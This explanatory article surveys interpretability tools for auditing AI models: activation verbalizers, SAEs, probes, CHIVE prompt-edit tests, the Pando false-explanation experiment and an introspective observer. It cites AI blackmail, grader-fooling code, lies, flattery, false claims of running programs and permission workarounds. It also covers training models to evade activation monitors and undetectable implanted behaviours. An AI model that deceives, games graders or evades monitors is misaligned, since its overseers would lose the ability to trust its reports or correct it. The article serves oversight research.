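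That test used 12 simulated scenarios and scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged below 2. Adding more training tasks meant to teach aligned behaviour also lowered the score, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so the improvement came from changes it had made for other reasons.

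The investigation led Anthropic to add tests that combine mixed signs about whether a network is real with a task that has no permitted solution. No earlier test had combined the two, which is partly why the audit before Mythos 5's release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic also says it has renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the security changes, including closer monitoring and stricter isolation of training environments.

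None of these changes depended on reading activations, and neither did the new training data that reduced blackmail in Claude models, which researchers found by comparing datasets. The language-switching data is the clearest example here of activation readings revealing a specific fault that a developer could fix, although the paper doesn't describe a repair.

### Mostly the developer's own findings

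Anthropic's staff made all of these NLA findings about Claude. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so other researchers can check the company's analysis of what the model wrote and did, but they can't repeat the NLA readings without the model's activations.

The company also decides which cases to publish. A reading that helped an investigator find faulty data makes a good case study, but one that misled an investigator for a week may never be published. The published cases therefore can't show how often the method succeeds.

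Some outside checking has begun. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI's work on the other incident is also independent of the company. Where developers publish weights and checkpoints, outsiders can look for natural tendencies themselves, as Parikh did with brand preferences in the Olmo models.

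### What the laboratories now want from this research

Interpretability teams used to put much of their effort into working out, piece by piece, how a network computes its answers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team uses experiments to measure progress on these problems, which include finding out what caused a case of apparent misalignment and monitoring models with tools such as probes.

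In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, named Anthropic's work on test awareness, part of its audit of the production model Claude Sonnet 4.5, as one of the case studies that had influenced him.

OpenAI's best-known result in this area is the "toxic persona" feature. Its researchers found the feature in models they had deliberately fine-tuned on bad data, so it isn't an example of a problem that arose on its own in a production model.

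Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Its two main practical aims are to monitor models for misalignment that they don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

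One reason for the change is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

NLAs are too slow to do this monitoring alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run one on every token during a production model's reinforcement learning, though probes and SAEs might need little enough compute.

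## Do the tools tell an auditor more than the model's outputs do?

Anthropic's investigators had the transcripts as well as the activation readings. A careful reader might have reached the same conclusions from the transcripts alone, so it is hard to tell how much the readings added.

A fair test gives two equally able auditors the model's outputs, but gives only one of them the tool. The tool has to improve that auditor's results to pass. The comparison can mislead if the auditors differ in ability. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, NLA explanations helped Qwen3-8B, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with just the text.

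Some early tests of these tools could not show whether the activations mattered. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a benchmark of factual questions, such as what currency is used in a country named in a text. A forerunner of the activation oracle answered 64% of the questions correctly from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama given only the text also scored 64%. With a model from Mistral, the score was 68% using the text alone and 61% using the activations.

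Li and colleagues also found that when the describing model had learned something the model under study had not, it tended to answer using that information. An auditor checking whether a model had learned a dangerous fact could therefore get an answer based on what the describing model had learned instead.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes have matched or beaten black-box monitors on several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. But white-box tools did not reliably help the auditing agent in AuditBench.

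### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a large comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. They built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour and tests what causes it.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave 9 as the top of the range, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

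CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent running on the same model thinks of possible causes. It tests them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers for each edit.
4. A language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

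The researchers then turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between.

A second agent received the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. They could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma for each of the three models used as the agent.

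| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, or when they let Qwen write out its reasoning. Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

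### Why the tools did not help

The agents did pay attention to the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The agent was assessing a claim that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The NLA's explanations didn't indicate that Gemma distinguished programs that generate text from those that don't, and the agent correctly concluded that adding this requirement to the prompt wouldn't change the answer.

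In another case, the NLA misled the agent. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc". It had copied this from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The NLA's explanations mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. An agent with only the transcript had noticed where the name came from.

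The NLA made agents more likely to predict that an edit would change nothing. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools' output rarely connects a cause with its effect. It usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. Only three of the 479 true claims had an NLA explanation with an explicit statement that one caused the other. Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

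This may also explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviour. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause was two words already visible in the text, "max" and "min". An auditor who sees that they are active still doesn't know whether renaming them would matter.

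Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit using multiple-choice questions. They marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last, then used NLA explanations to judge whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Results stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

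### Do real audits ask different questions?

Anthropic uses these tools in its own audits. In a shorter post, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might still be useful there. Most of the behaviour CHIVE finds is simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average.

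The first reason is still only a hypothesis, and the tools' failure on the simpler cases is not encouraging. The third is also uncertain, because NLAs often invent details and a striking reading may be invented.

The point about beliefs is stronger. If a tool detects that a model suspects it is being tested, that is useful to know even before anyone finds out whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that claims about a model's beliefs usually suggest that those beliefs affected what it did. For example, finding that a model thought a way around its permissions was legitimate is reassuring only if it would have held back had it thought otherwise. They conclude that the tools provide only "suggestive evidence" for causal claims, which investigators should ideally confirm by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that audit reports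 distinguish what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed.

Another common defence of the tools is that they suggest ideas for investigators to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four Claude behaviours that an NLA had helped to explain, including the Russian answers to English questions. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for the five most likely explanations. For every behaviour, the cause that the NLA researchers had reported was among the first three explanations in at least six of the ten attempts.

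There were only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, a developer might have got the idea of mistranslated training data just by asking a chatbot. The tools may be more useful for finding unnoticed problems in large numbers of transcripts.

### Models that give false explanations

White-box tools should be most useful when a model can't or won't explain itself. But it is often unclear whether an auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model a better question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and presents an experiment designed to control for it.

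Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. Each copy followed its own rule, which used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts.

An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to work out the rule behind them and predict 90 more. It could also see either the model's own explanations or the output of one white-box tool. The table shows the share of decisions it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

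| Extra information | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models with no explanation training | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
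| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they were truthful. When they gave false explanations or had not learned to explain themselves, only the two gradient-based methods reliably helped, by roughly three to five points.

Gradients measure how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to each fact, which is close to what the agent needed to know. Relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them. Scores from SAE features were no better than chance at separating facts in the rule from the others. The logit lens and SAE features therefore had much the same weakness as the tools in the CHIVE test. That test did not include gradients, so it is unknown whether they would have helped there.

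A simple black-box program did almost as well as relevance patching. It searched for rules that fitted the ten decisions, then predicted the remaining ones by a vote among those rules. On the models with false explanations, 78.5% of its predictions were right. The program had an unfair advantage, because the form of the rules was built into it, but its success shows that better analysis of the outputs can sometimes replace access to the internals.

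The white-box advantage was largest when the agent had little information. With only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching added about ten points for models that gave false explanations or none. The agent also couldn't choose which inputs to test, as a real auditor could, so black-box auditing was probably harder than it needs to be. On the other hand, real tendencies rarely depend on a few neatly labelled facts. If most white-box tools don't help in such a simple setting, they may do no better in a real audit.

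### Searching stored activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether SAEs and activation oracles reveal more than a simple search would.

They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored the resulting 26 million activations with the surrounding text. The documents came from a general collection similar to those used for training SAEs. To interpret a new activation, an agent looks up the most similar stored ones and reads their texts to find a common theme. It then subtracts the direction for that theme and searches again for the next one. The agent never sees the text that produced the new activation.

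The search was better than the trained tools at most tasks. At detecting whether a text contained a particular concept, it had an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for the activation oracle and 0.70 for the SAE. When the texts without the concept were on closely related topics, the figures were 0.86, 0.76 and 0.69. Another task used a model that had learned not to mention which gender it assumed the user to be. The search identified that gender 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the oracle and 72% for the SAE. The oracle was better at finding secret words, with 80% against 73% for the search and 51% for the SAE.

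Like an SAE, the search depends on suitable text. It did poorly on summaries of proposed laws until the researchers added legal documents. Adding documents is much easier than training a new SAE, though an auditor still has to notice that relevant text is missing.

This result suggests that much of the trained tools' output comes from matching an activation with similar ones from ordinary text. An auditor with access to the weights may be able to get most of the benefit without training a tool. The search still needs the model's activations, so the result doesn't favour black-box auditing.

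### Plausible features in untrained networks

A tool should give different results for a trained model and for one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs trained on Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. They compared the two sets of SAEs on how well feature labels predicted when each feature was active.

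In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, the labels worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. This is possible because a random network still responds consistently to the same word. An SAE could learn a feature that is active whenever the text contains "Fanta", and the label "Fanta" would be accurate even though the network contains no information about soft drinks. When the researchers gave each word different random numbers every time it appeared, the labels were hardly better than chance.

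Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Scores for trained and random networks also differed more clearly in smaller models. An SAE can therefore find concepts that a model has learned, but an accurate label doesn't prove that a feature represents one.

Failing to find a feature for a hidden goal proves little either, because an SAE trained from a different random start might have contained one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one example from Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

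### Training a model to report on itself

The best recent evidence that internal access helps comes from a different kind of tool, described in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The paper adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on the activations behind the assistant's answers. Researchers trained it to answer questions about the assistant, taking the correct answers from the assistant's actual behaviour.

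They then tested whether the observer could detect problems such as flattery, lies and false claims to have run a program. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read only the transcript, 0.796 for an activation oracle, and 0.776 for the assistant itself when asked directly.

To test whether the shared weights mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions and answers. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the transcript reader scored higher without this training, so the two models may have been poor choices for the comparison.

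When the observer and the transcript reader reasoned before answering, they tied at about 0.82. The observer's best result is still higher than the transcript reader's best, but the researchers tested only one assistant, and some of their test sets were small. They also didn't test the observer on models with planted hidden goals.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a related experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The results might differ because of the task or the size of the models, but nobody has yet tested which.

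### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose 10% of models have a certain hidden tendency, and a tool detects it in half of them without ever raising a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the tendency and the tool catches 50. The other 950 get a clean result, including 50 that have the tendency. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single model:

P(tendency | clean result) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

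The clean result reduces the estimated risk from 10% to 5.3%, which is useful but far from proof. If the tool detected only a fifth of cases, the estimate would still be 8.2%. Nobody knows the detection rate for tendencies that arise naturally.

A clean result from a second tool with the same detection rate would lower the risk from 5.3% to 2.7% if the two tools' misses were unrelated, but the risk would stay at 5.3% if both tools missed exactly the same models. Likewise, if an auditor has already tested the model's outputs, a clean white-box result adds reassurance only if the tool can catch cases that the output tests miss.

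False alarms would make a positive result less convincing. If the tool also flagged 10% of the 900 models without the tendency, it would flag 140 models in total, and only 50 of them (36%) would have the tendency.

Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat the lack of a worrying explanation as proof that nothing is wrong. A tool can fail to report information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activations of models with a secret word. An oracle could fail to name the word even though a probe could still detect it in the oracle's own activations.

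Training a model against a tool could make the tool's clean results even less reliable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. Models can also be trained to defeat activation monitors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect certain implanted behaviours.
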